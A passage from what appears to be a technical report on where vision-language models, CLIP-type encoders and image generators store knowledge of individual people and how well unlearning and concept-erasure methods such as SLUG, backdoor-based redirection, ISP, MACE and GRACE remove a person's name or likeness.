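| 30 | 0.001 | 0.366 |
| 48 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| 200 | 0.328 | 0.293 |

The weak penalty makes Musk's representation look more spread out than it probably is. With that setting, a feature can rank near the top even if it is equally active with or without Musk's name, so that editing it does nothing. With the full penalty, 20 features were enough, but 10 were not enough at any setting. The researchers tested only Musk this way, so the number may differ for other people.

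As a group, the features for Musk also responded to descriptions of him. The prompt "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the response to his name, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%. The groups for different people could overlap, most clearly for the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo.

Editing these groups changed the generated faces of the eight targets much more than those of related people whom the researchers were trying to preserve. The average similarity to the original faces was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the related people. These averages exclude pictures in which the software found no face, including about a fifth of the pictures of the targets. The experiment supports the third claim for groups of features that lead from a name to a face, but it doesn't show how an image encoder gets from a face to a name.

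The table sets the main results against the three claims.

| What researchers studied | Responds to the person? | Only to that person? | Does changing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons (Quian Quiroga and colleagues) | Yes, and in a few cases to the written name | Often not | Not tested |
| Trump neuron in CLIP (Goh and colleagues) | Yes | Nearly, but only at the highest activations | Likely, but tested only for emotions |
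| Caption neurons (Schwettmann and colleagues; Pan and colleagues) | Tested on objects, not people | Unclear | Yes, for objects |
| Groups of features in Stable Diffusion (Shivam and colleagues) | Yes, to names and descriptions | Not always | Yes, for generated faces |

### Why deleting one neuron would remove few people

A model can represent far more people than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. If each person needed a separate neuron, a layer of 2,560 neurons could represent at most 2,560 people, whereas the same layer has about 2.8 billion combinations of three neurons. Many of those would be too similar to tell apart, but the rest could still represent a great many people.

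This makes it difficult to delete one person. Suppose a photograph of Anna Berg activates four neurons, which respond to Scandinavia, red hair, courtrooms and local newspapers. They add 5, 4, 4 and 3 points to the score for her name, a total of 16, and the next-best name has 11. If the developer switches off the red-hair neuron, her name still scores highest with 12, and the model gets worse at recognising everyone else with red hair. Switching off all four neurons would remove her name, but it would also damage the model's handling of all four subjects.

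Deleting real neurons could cause the same kind of damage. Deleting the Trump neuron would remove part of the model's representation of Pence. Goh and colleagues also found a neuron that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, so deleting it to remove someone called Philip would also affect how the model represents the city and the country.

Editing a direction is more precise, because the developer can reduce one combination of neuron activations and leave the neurons otherwise working. Some of the removal methods described later do this. This helps only if the direction mainly represents one person, and the overlap between Messi and Ronaldo shows that it may not.

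### From celebrities to private individuals

Nearly all the people studied in artificial networks are very famous, and fame probably affects how a model represents someone. In CLIP, people who appeared more often in the data seemed more likely to have a neuron. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude, where features for rarer concepts tended to appear only in larger autoencoders. A private person may therefore have neither a neuron nor a feature that current tools can find.

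The lack of a dedicated neuron would not mean that the model had failed to learn a person. The Identity Inference Attack detected about three in five people who had only 25 to 50 pictures among 400 million, and it is unlikely that each had a neuron. A developer who found no Berg neuron would learn very little about whether the model could still name Berg.

A private person might be easier or harder to remove than a celebrity. A model associates Trump with slogans, hats, relatives and colleagues, all of which could help to bring back his name after an edit. Berg would have fewer such associations. But if the model represents her almost entirely with neurons that it also uses for other people, a developer may be able to remove little without affecting those people too.

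## Where does a vision-language model keep what it knows about a person?

Suppose someone shows a generative vision-language model a photograph of Anna Berg and asks, "Where does this person live?" To answer from what it has learned, the model has to connect the face to Berg's identity, and her identity to a town. A developer who wants to remove Berg from the model could try to break either step, so it would help to know which weights carry out each one.

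A vision-language model probably keeps most of what it knows about a person in its language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which researchers often use to study this question, the language model has 32 layers. It keeps a vector for every visual token and every token of the question, and each layer updates these vectors in two stages. Attention copies information between positions, for example from the picture to the words "this person". A feed-forward network (usually called an MLP) then processes each position separately. The answer comes from the vector at the last position, so information about the face has to reach that position by the final layer.

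### Knowing the face and the fact, but not the answer

Models often recall fewer facts from a picture than from a name, even about entities they can identify. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues measured this gap in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, using PopVQA, a set of 15,395 pictured entities, nearly two thirds of them celebrities. For each entity a model could name, they asked for the same fact in two ways, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"

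| Model | Entities it could name | Correct from the picture | Correct from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

When the question was about a spouse or parent, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture. The model had identified that person but not the relative.

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* found a larger drop, from 84.7% with a name to 42.05% with a picture, but it tested everyday things, food, landmarks and handwritten digits instead of people. The researchers also kept only questions the model got right when given both the name and the picture, which favours the version with the name.

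*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to timing. Earlier work on text-only models suggests that MLPs in the early layers add facts to a name. For example, the vector for "Space Needle" picks up information about Seattle as it passes through them. A typed name is present from the first layer, but LLaVA's visual tokens don't resemble word vectors, and a face's identity only becomes clear in the middle layers. By then, the vectors have already passed the MLPs that could have supplied the fact.

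Of the 14 models that Venhoff and colleagues tested, 11 recalled fewer facts from pictures than from text. Gemma 3, which its developers trained on images and text together from the start, did equally well with both. The researchers also took 100 questions that each of three LLaVA-type models got wrong but its original language model got right. They ran the language model on the name, copied its MLP outputs, and inserted them into early layers of the vision-language model. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. The result shows that those outputs were missing but is weaker evidence about why, because the inserted outputs may have contained the fact itself.

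Timing can't be the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues found some entities that two LLaVA variants could still name when the picture's vectors stopped changing before layer 5. Early recognition leaves many layers for the second step, yet the gap between picture and name was slightly larger for these entities (about 18 points) than for the rest (15 to 17 points). The identity may be present early without reaching the positions where the model needs it. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) similarly found that, on two-step text-only questions, models usually worked out the intermediate entity in early layers, often even when their final answer was wrong.

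Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers often improves its accuracy. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 73% to 79% for GPT-4o, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve. Once the model has written a name, it can look up the fact as it would for any typed name. An edit that stops a model from giving Berg's town directly may therefore fail if the model first writes "This is Anna Berg".

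The gap also seems to be smaller in some newer models. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two benchmarks covering many kinds of entity. The model named the entity for 35% and 47% of the questions, but answered only 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph. Supplying the name raised these scores to 8% and 14%, so most failures had a cause other than the missing name, such as the model not having learned the fact.

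These causes of failure mean very different things to someone checking a removal. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate them with follow-up questions. They first ask the model whether the picture shows the entity, giving its correct name, then repeat the question with three wrong names. If the model recognises the entity but gets the fact wrong, they ask for the fact again and include the name. A correct answer means the model had the fact but could not reach it from the picture, so an edit that causes this kind of failure has left the fact in place.

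### Following a face through the layers

Causal tracing is the usual way to find which parts of a network carry a piece of information. Researchers run the model normally, then corrupt the input so that the model no longer gives the same answer. They repeat the corrupted run many times, each time restoring one component to its value from the normal run. If the original answer comes back, that component carried information needed to produce it.

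In text-only models, researchers usually spoil the input by adding random noise to the few tokens of a name. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that this works badly with pictures, because noise in 576 visual tokens does too much damage for one component to undo. They changed the question instead. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model would ignore the picture. They then measured how much each restored component raised the probability P of the original answer O:

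$$\text{effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(O)-P_{\text{spoiled}}(O)$$

In LLaVA-7B, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1 to 4. In the text-only version, with a typed name, they came from layers 4 to 7. Information from the picture mostly entered the question through about the last 36 visual tokens, and attention in layers 16 and 17 later passed it to the final position. About 1,500 of the test questions were on the work of real film directors, and the early layers mattered for those too.

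However, swapping the words may have affected the result. The spoiled question contains a new name, and restoring the early layers may just remove that name before the model uses it. If so, the trace shows where the model reads the question rather than where it recognises the face.

While LLaVA-1.5-7B was naming the entity in a picture, Cohen and colleagues replaced only the picture's vectors at a chosen layer with those from a picture of another entity. When they did this at any layer up to 14, the model named the second entity. At around layer 20 it named the first instead, by which point the first identity had moved to later positions. In another test, they stopped the picture's vectors from changing after a chosen layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed about 13 layers of processing to match two related models, so the vectors that leave its projector don't yet contain the identity in a form it can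 use.

### Three tests on invented people

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough search for where a model stores identity in particular. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on profiles of invented people from the MLLMU-Bench benchmark, each with a face and a set of facts, and then ran three tests.

**Causal tracing.** Ko and colleagues ran two separate traces. For "Where does this person live?", they swapped the photograph for another person's. For "Where does Jane Doe live?", they swapped the name. They scored each run by the log-probability of the whole correct answer a, given the image I and the question q:

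$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t\mid a_{<t},I,q),\qquad \mathrm{IE}=S_{\text{restored}}-S_{\text{spoiled}}$$

IE stands for indirect effect. Suppose the model answers "Munich" with a probability of 0.60 when given the right photograph and 0.01 when given the wrong one. If restoring one MLP raises the probability with the wrong photograph to 0.20, the indirect effect is log 0.20 − log 0.01, or about 3.0. Restoring the probability to 0.60 would give about 4.1.

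For names, the MLPs with the largest effects were in layers 0 to 5, at the positions of the name. For faces, they were in layers 7 to 12, at the positions of the picture. Attention mattered most at the last position, in middle to late layers, where it gathers information for the answer.

**Weight transplant.** A component can carry information without storing it, much as a cable does. To test for storage, the researchers took the original LLaVA, which had never seen these people, and replaced some of its weights with those of the fine-tuned model. If the transplanted weights store the facts, the original model should start to know them. For a type of component m (MLP or attention) in layers 0 to N, the gain is the average rise in the score over the set of questions D:

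$$\Delta(m,N)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[S_{\text{transplant}(m,N)}-S_{\text{original}}\right]$$

Transplanting the MLP weights alone gave 79% of the gain from transplanting both MLP and attention weights, and transplanting the attention weights alone gave 58%. Ko and colleagues also calculated each additional MLP layer's contribution, which was largest in layers 8 to 15. These layers partly overlap with the ones that the trace found for faces.

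**Fisher overlap.** The third test asks where an edit would do least damage to the model's sight. For each person, Ko and colleagues wrote questions that need stored knowledge ("Where does this person live?") and questions that need only the picture ("What color is this person's hair?"). They then estimated how strongly each weight θ<sub>j</sub> affects the answers to each type of question c. This estimate is called Fisher information:

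$$F_j^{(c)}=\mathbb{E}_{q\in Q^{(c)}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2\right],\qquad \rho(M)=\cos\left(F_M^{\text{knowledge}},F_M^{\text{visual}}\right)$$

The overlap ρ for a module M is near 1 if the same weights matter for both knowledge questions and visual questions, and near 0 if different weights do. For example, if three weights have importance values of (9, 1, 0) for knowledge questions and (8, 2, 0) for visual questions, the overlap is 0.99. If the visual values were (0, 1, 9), it would be 0.01. The overlap was highest in the image encoder and the projector, lower in the language model's attention, and lowest in its MLPs.

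From these tests, Ko and colleagues conclude that early-to-middle MLPs in the language model store identity, and that developers can edit them with relatively little harm to vision. All three tests gave similar results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Ko and colleagues repeated the tracing on Qwen3-VL-8B, the highest-ranked layers were more spread out, from layer 8 to layer 22 of 36.

### How much do the three tests establish?

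The transplant percentages add up to 137%, so they can't be shares of a divided store. Each type of weight can do part of the other's work. This has an awkward consequence for removal. Suppose a developer returned every MLP weight to its value before fine-tuning and left the new attention weights in place. The result would be the same as the attention-only transplant, provided the fine-tuning had changed nothing else, and it would still show 58% of the gain. (This is 58% of a rise in log-probability, which doesn't mean that the model would get 58% of the facts right.)

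Some of the gain may also come from learning how answers are usually phrased rather than from knowledge of the people, because the original model had never seen the benchmark's questions. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in text-only models in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They trained one model on the facts they wanted to test and another on sentences of the same form about other facts. When they combined the two, most of the attention weights could come from the model trained on the other facts. The tested facts came mainly from the MLPs in later layers and from the matrix that processes attention's output. Ko and colleagues could add the same control by transplanting weights from a model trained on a different group of invented people.

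The layer-by-layer figures also depend on the order in which the layers were transplanted. Ko and colleagues started with the bottom layer and worked upwards, so if two layers hold the same information, the figures attribute it to the lower one.

The overlap test assesses whether an edit is safe, so it provides little evidence about where the model stores facts. Every question about a picture depends on the image encoder, so its weights would overlap heavily wherever the facts were stored. The test also measures overlap between knowledge of a person and vision, but a developer removing Berg would worry at least as much about damaging what the model knows about other people.

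A bigger problem is that other methods point to different parts of the same family of models:

| Study | What the researchers did | Where they found the largest effect in LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Replaced words such as "this director" with a name | MLPs in layers 1–4 |
| Ko and colleagues | Swapped a typed name | MLPs in layers 0–5 |
| Ko and colleagues | Swapped the photograph | MLPs in layers 7–12 |
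| Venhoff and colleagues | Added noise to the picture's tokens | Middle to late layers, at the last position only |
| Pan and colleagues | Ranked neurons by direct contribution to the next word | Mostly higher layers |

Some of these results are compatible. The first two both came from swapping words, which would explain why both point to very early layers. Pan and colleagues measured direct contributions to the output, so they were likely to find the last steps before the output. But Venhoff and colleagues found no important site at the picture's positions in LLaVA, where Ko and colleagues found the largest MLP effects for faces.

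The fine-tuning may explain this conflict. Ko and colleagues taught LLaVA facts together with faces, so the model could learn to connect a face to a town without using the name. For a real person, the model usually has to connect the face to facts that its language model learned earlier from text and stored under a name.

The accuracy figures give this explanation some support. On one part of the benchmark, Ko and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaVA correctly answered 69% of questions about people from their pictures, but only 36% from their names. LLaVA-1.5-7B did better with names for the mostly real people in PopVQA. The comparison is rough because the picture and name questions may differ in difficulty, but a reversal this large suggests that the model accesses the two kinds of knowledge differently.

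Ko and colleagues warn that knowledge of real people may be less localised, because the web repeats information about a person in many forms. The fine-tuning may also have limited where the knowledge could be stored. If it changed only the language model, as the unlearning methods they compare do, the image encoder could not have stored anything new.

### Does finding the layers tell a developer where to edit?

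One approach is to edit a fact where the model stores it, and Basu and colleagues had some success with this. They edited a single early MLP layer to correct LLaVA's answers to about 450 questions, and the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82. Editing middle or late layers worked less well. But they were adding facts, and an edit can add a new fact at one layer even if the model stores its existing facts elsewhere.

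Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that tracing shows where to edit, using GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They traced 652 facts, then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact at various layers. Edits did not work best at the layers where the trace was strongest for that fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%, so some layers were good places to edit whichever fact was involved.

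The researchers also tried erasing facts, which is closer to what Berg wants. Across all the editing tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that one layer can override what an earlier or later layer has added, and write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Ko and colleagues knew of this result and tested their choice of layers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to stop giving the facts about some of the invented people, changing a different set of layers each time. The sets of MLP layers were equal in size.

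| Layers changed | Correct about people to forget | Correct about other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| MLPs with the largest tracing effects | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLPs with middling effects | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLPs with the smallest effects | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention around its tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Changing the MLPs with the largest effects gave the best trade-off. Changing random MLPs or those with the smallest effects wrecked the model, though a gentler edit to those layers might have been more selective. Each result comes from a single training run. In the last row, changing the attention layers removed little despite their strong tracing effect, which is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues.

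The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hase and colleagues show that tracing a fact doesn't reveal the best layer for editing it. Ko and colleagues use tracing to choose one set of layers for everybody. When they repeated the trace on four other groups of 25 people, they found the same seven layers for three groups and a set that differed by one for the fourth. The trace therefore seems to find layers that handle people in general. It may give a developer a sensible place to start, but it doesn't separate Berg from anyone else whose facts pass through the same layers.

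### How to test this on real people

The tracing test would be the easiest to repeat, because it needs no fine-tuning. Researchers could take people whom an unmodified model can already name, choose facts it recalls correctly from their pictures, and swap the photographs as Ko and colleagues did. The model would need to recognise enough celebrities, which rules out InternVL3.5, judging by *VLMs Need Words*. Qwen2-VL, which named 3,143 entities in PopVQA, would be a better candidate. If the effects for celebrities again peaked in early-to-middle MLPs at the picture's positions, the fine-tuning would be less of a worry.

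The transplant is harder because it requires a model that lacks the person but is otherwise the same. One option is to choose people who became known only after the developers collected their training data, train a copy of the model on ordinary news articles and photographs of them, then transplant the copy's weights into the original. Nief and colleagues tried something similar in text, using Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after Gemma, the model they studied. The routes they had found with template sentences were still there but weaker, which suggests that tidy training data can make knowledge look more localised than it usually is.

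Finally, researchers would have to edit the layers the tests identify and compare those edits with edits to other layers that do the same amount of damage to the rest of the model. They should test each person with new photographs and with the typed name. If only edits to the identified layers removed the facts in both tests, Ko and colleagues' conclusion would hold for real people. If editing several sets of layers worked equally well, Hase and colleagues' explanation would be more likely, and a successful edit would be poor evidence that the edited layers had stored the facts.

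## How is a person removed from CLIP-type models and image generators?

A developer can stop a CLIP-type model from naming Anna Berg by moving the vector for her face, the vector for her name, or both. For image generators, most methods change how a typed name affects the picture. In both kinds of model, it is fairly easy to stop a name from working, but harder to do so without making the model worse at handling other people. The person's likeness also often stays in the model and can be reached by asking in another way.

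### One step in one layer

The method known as SLUG changes a single layer of the model in a single step. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, searched the captions of LAION-400M for each person's name and used the 1,000 to 6,000 pairs they found as the forget set. About 7,900 other pairs served as the retain set. The edit has four steps:

1. Calculate how each weight affects S, the average cosine similarity between the person's pictures and captions. This gives the forget gradient. CLIP's usual training loss on the retain set gives a retain gradient in the same way.
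2. Give each layer l, with weights θ<sub>l</sub>, a score for importance and a score for alignment:

$$\text{importance}(l)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}S\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert},\qquad \text{alignment}(l)=\cos\left(\nabla_{\theta_l}S,\ \nabla_{\theta_l}L_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

3. Look for a layer with high importance and an alignment near 0. The two gradients are then at right angles, so a small step that weakens the person's match should barely affect anyone else's.
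4. Move that layer's weights along the forget gradient, and search for the step size λ that best balances forgetting against damage on a small set of test images:

$$\theta_l^{\text{new}}=\theta_l-\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_l}S$$

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with Elon Musk. The edit removed CLIP's strong match between his pictures and his name, and changed the scores for other people only slightly. In their main comparison, the edit cut CLIP's accuracy at naming the target from 73.05% to 0%. Accuracy on a set of 100 celebrities fell from 61.38% to 58.32%, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with everyday objects, fell from 60.12% to 59.96%.

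Other methods did more harm, mostly to face recognition. Gradient ascent with a low learning rate also reduced the target's accuracy to 0% and left ImageNet accuracy at 60.03%, but it cut accuracy on the celebrities to 53.86%. A developer who tested only on everyday objects would have missed nearly all of this damage.

The choice of layer affects the amount of this damage but hardly affects forgetting. When Cai and colleagues edited a randomly chosen layer, accuracy on the target still fell to 0%, while ImageNet accuracy dropped to 33.38%. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores something.

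A score of 0% means only that the correct name no longer ranks first. SLUG can edit either the image encoder or the text encoder, and editing the text encoder does not change the vectors for the person's photographs. Cai and colleagues say they cannot claim to have completely removed the targeted people from the model.

A single layer may also be too little if the model spreads a person over many. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, therefore edit several layers or attention heads. They combine the two considerations in one score, where g<sub>f</sub> is the gradient of a loss that grows as the person's match weakens, g<sub>r</sub> is the retain gradient, and α sets how much the angle between them counts:

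$$\phi(l)=\frac{\lVert g_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}\,\bigl(1-\cos(g_f,g_r)\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

RAZOR edits every layer whose score passes a threshold. If the model still recognises the person, RAZOR recalculates the scores and adds one more layer, repeating this for up to six rounds. Another term in the training objective limits how far the similarities drift from those of the original model.

On CLIP and LAION-400M, Ranjan and colleagues report 40% accuracy on the forget set and 94% on the retain set, against 48% and 88% for SLUG. Their test seems to offer the model only two captions, in which case guessing would score 50% and an accuracy of 40% would not mean that the removal failed. For the same reason, these figures are not comparable with the 0% that Cai and colleagues measured.

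### Redirecting a name or a face

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) used backdoors to protect privacy, with a person's name or face as the trigger and a neutral vector as the response.

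To remove Joe Biden's name, they took ordinary captions and replaced a random word with it, which gave sentences like "A boat Joe Biden a lake". They then trained a copy of the text encoder to treat the name as if it were the word "human". The copy M̃ starts out identical to the original encoder M, and training minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\cos\bigl(M(x),\tilde M(x)\bigr)-\frac{\alpha}{|Z|}\sum_{x\in Z}\cos\bigl(\Delta,\tilde M(x)\bigr)+\beta\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta\rVert$$

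The first term keeps the vectors for ordinary captions T where they were. The second moves the vectors for captions Z, which contain the name, towards the neutral target Δ. The third penalises large changes to the weights, and α and β set the balance between the terms.

The edit worked very well for names. The researchers tested it on celebrities whom their own Identity Inference Attack had detected. After the edit, the attack detected none of them, even when the researchers removed 64 names at once. ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 0.05 percentage points. The choice of neutral word hardly mattered, and even "child" worked for adult actors.

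For faces, the researchers pasted pictures of the person at random positions onto ordinary photographs and trained the image encoder to output the average vector of many people's faces. About 30 pictures per person were enough. When one or two people were removed, the attack again found nobody, but it started working again as more people were removed. Removing 64 faces also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.73 points.

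Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest two reasons why faces are harder than names. A face changes with angle, lighting and age, and the encoder has to redirect every version, while a name always has the same spelling. Face vectors also lie closer together than name vectors, so moving one person without moving others is difficult. When the researchers edited both encoders, the attack failed for every number of people they tried.

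A more basic problem is that the encoder must recognise Berg's face before it can send it to the average vector. The earlier layers probably still represent her identity, and the backdoor hides it only at the output. If so, the method is suppression by this report's definition, even though it changes the weights. The edit to the text encoder is also tied to one spelling. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect that "Terminator" might still lead to Arnold Schwarzenegger after they remove his name.

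### Removing identity from every vector

A developer can try to remove whatever makes any face recognisable, instead of targeting one person. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Measurement to Mitigation* with Identity Sanitization Projection (ISP), which changes the encoder's output vectors but not the encoder itself.

They take several photographs each of m people and average the vectors for each person, which mostly cancels out differences in pose, lighting and background. Subtracting the overall average μ from each person's average μ<sub>i</sub> shows how people differ from one another. These differences form the columns of a matrix M. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix, then gives the r directions along which people differ most. With these directions as the columns of U<sub>r</sub>, the projection is

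$$M=[\mu_1-\mu,\dots,\mu_m-\mu]=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad P=I-U_rU_r^{\top},\qquad \tilde z=\frac{Pz}{\lVert Pz\rVert}$$

Multiplying a vector z by P removes its components along the identity directions, and dividing the result by its length restores it to length 1. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and the only identity direction is the first axis, multiplying by P gives (0, 0.48, 0.64), and dividing by its length, 0.8, gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). For CLIP, George and colleagues removed 192 directions from vectors of 512 numbers.

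They tested the method on CelebA-20 and VGGFace2-20, two sets of celebrity photographs with 20 per person. They used 320 people to find the directions, 80 to set the threshold and 80 others for the test. An attacker with 16 pictures of each person in the training group trained a linear verifier, which decides whether two vectors come from pictures of the same person. The threshold was meant to make the verifier accept one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The table shows how many pairs of the same person the verifier accepted for CLIP.

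| Test set | No projection | Directions from the same dataset | Directions from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-20 | 19.8% | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| VGGFace2-20 | 14.1% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

CLIP's 13.0% on CelebA-20 after the projection is more than a thousand times the 0.01% expected by chance at this threshold, so it does not fit George and colleagues' description of identity as close to chance. The CelebA-20 results are also unstable. Another set of runs in the same paper, with the same number of directions, gives 7.3% before the projection and 3.5% after. The test set has only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

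The mathematical argument for ISP covers only linear verifiers. The projection permanently deletes 192 directions from each vector, but the other 320 could still encode identity non-linearly. If a non-linear network could match faces from the projected vectors, ISP would have hidden identity from linear verifiers without erasing it.

George and colleagues trained a small non-linear network, and on CelebA-20 its success with CLIP fell from 26.9% to 0.5%. The network probably failed to find information that was still there, because a non-linear network should be able to do at least what a linear verifier does, and the linear verifier still accepted 13.0%. The researchers say that this test does not guarantee protection against a stronger attacker.

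ISP weakens recognition of everyone, so it does not meet a request like Berg's. It could suit a shop that uses image vectors only to find duplicate listings, but not a developer whose model must still identify politicians. Nobody would need to send in photographs to benefit. Because ISP leaves the encoder unchanged, anyone who has the weights can leave out the projection.

### Forgetting one person or a whole type of caption

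In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) tested how well removal methods erase only the intended information. They invented 774 people and paired about 60,000 generated pictures of them with captions containing private details, such as a phone number, job or blood type. They then trained two CLIP models from scratch on the same 400 million ordinary image-caption pairs, adding the private data to only one. Training took about 65 hours on 128 high-end GPUs.

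An unlearning method uses only the forget set, which contains all the details about some people and half the details about others. The researchers hold back the remaining details, along with data about another group of people, to check for damage caused by unlearning.

The table compares the two models with four of the nine methods tested. The retrieval score is 1 if the model always ranks the right caption first among 2,001, and approaches 0 as the caption ranks lower. The next two columns give the average cosine similarity between pictures and their private captions.

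| Model or method | Retrieval of forgotten captions | Similarity, forget set | Similarity, people to keep | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with private data | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
| Trained without it | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 63.3% |
| Retraining with generic captions | 0.055 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 62.9% |
| Retraining with shuffled captions | 0.004 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 54.8% |
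| VLUnlearn | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 63.8% |
| CLIPErase | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 63.4% |

An ideal method would lower the score on the forget set to 0.142 and keep it at 0.321 for the people who should remain. Selvas-Sala and colleagues report that generic captions make the model forget too little, shuffled captions damage the whole model, and methods such as CLIPErase make it forget too much.

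The two similarity columns are almost identical for every method, including the five not in the table. None of the methods seems to have singled out the people in the forget set. They weakened the link between faces and captions with private details for everyone, including people whose data the method did not use. The benchmark does not include retrieval scores for the people to keep, so the model might still find some of their captions. CLIPErase also pushed the similarity far below that of the model never trained on the data, and this gap is a sign of the removal.

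The nine methods did not include SLUG, the backdoor method or ISP. The model also learned the invented people's faces poorly. After training on the private data, it picked the right name for only 8.4% of the pictures of people it was supposed to forget completely.

### How a name steers a picture

In a generator such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector e<sub>j</sub>. The network that removes the noise then reads these vectors through cross-attention. Each position in the unfinished picture has a vector q, which the network compares with every token to decide how much to take from it:

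$$a_j=\frac{\exp\left(q\cdot W_Ke_j/\sqrt d\right)}{\sum_k\exp\left(q\cdot W_Ke_k/\sqrt d\right)},\qquad o=\sum_j a_j\,W_Ve_j$$

Here d is the length of q, and o is what the position receives. W<sub>K</sub> determines how strongly a token attracts attention, and W<sub>V</sub> determines what it contributes. With the prompt "Bill Clinton walking", positions where a face is forming can receive a large share of o from the tokens of the name.

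A developer can therefore change the vectors e<sub>j</sub> by editing the text encoder, or change W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>V</sub> so that the network processes the name differently. Newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use a different form of attention that processes the words and picture together. But the prompt still enters through the text encoder, as Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEA*.

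### Erasing celebrities from image generators

Researchers call this kind of removal concept erasure, because the same methods work on artistic styles, cartoon characters and nudity. ESD (2023), one of the first such methods, trains the generator to move away from whatever the name would normally add to the picture. It does this by changing the cross-attention layers, according to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of concept erasure methods.

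MACE, which followed in 2024, can erase many people at once. It looks for new matrices that treat a celebrity's name like a substitute such as "a person". *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) gives the calculation, which applies to both W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>V</sub>:

$$W_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{W'}\sum_n\lVert W'e_n^{\text{target}}-We_n^{\text{substitute}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_m\lVert W'e_m^{\text{keep}}-We_m^{\text{keep}}\rVert^2$$

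The first sum makes the network treat the name as the substitute, and the second preserves how it handles other words. Together they form a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so this step needs no gradual training. *MACE* (2024) then trains a small add-on for each celebrity and merges all the add-ons into the model. In one example, it removed Bill Clinton's likeness and a painter's style together.

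The usual test also comes from MACE, and *UnHype* (2026) describes it. Researchers erase 100 celebrities from a model, keep another 100, and generate pictures with prompts such as "a photo of" and the name. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a program that recognises famous faces, then identifies the person in each picture. The erasure works well if the detector rarely recognises the erased celebrities and still recognises the others. Nobody could run this test for Berg, because the detector recognises only celebrities.

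*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on smaller groups with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows how often the detector recognised each group.

| Method | 10 erased people | Others, after erasing 10 | 50 erased people | Others, after erasing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.8% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 90.1% |
| MACE | 1.6% | 86.4% | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| SPEED | 1.8% | 87.8% | 4.3% | 81.2% |
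| GRACE | 1.5% | 88.7% | 3.3% | 83.0% |

All three methods nearly always prevent a recognisable likeness when the user types the person's name. They differ in how much they degrade likenesses of other people, and this damage grows with the number of people they erase. A developer who received thousands of removal requests could therefore expect worse results than these.

GRACE limits the harm by intervening only when it seems necessary. Gong and colleagues find the directions in the network's activations that vary most across prompts about the target, then train small add-on modules to change the picture mainly along those directions. During generation, the modules switch on only if the activations point strongly that way. The original weights don't change, so a user who downloads the model could remove the modules and generate the celebrity again. GRACE's good scores therefore come from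 a kind of filter inside the network.

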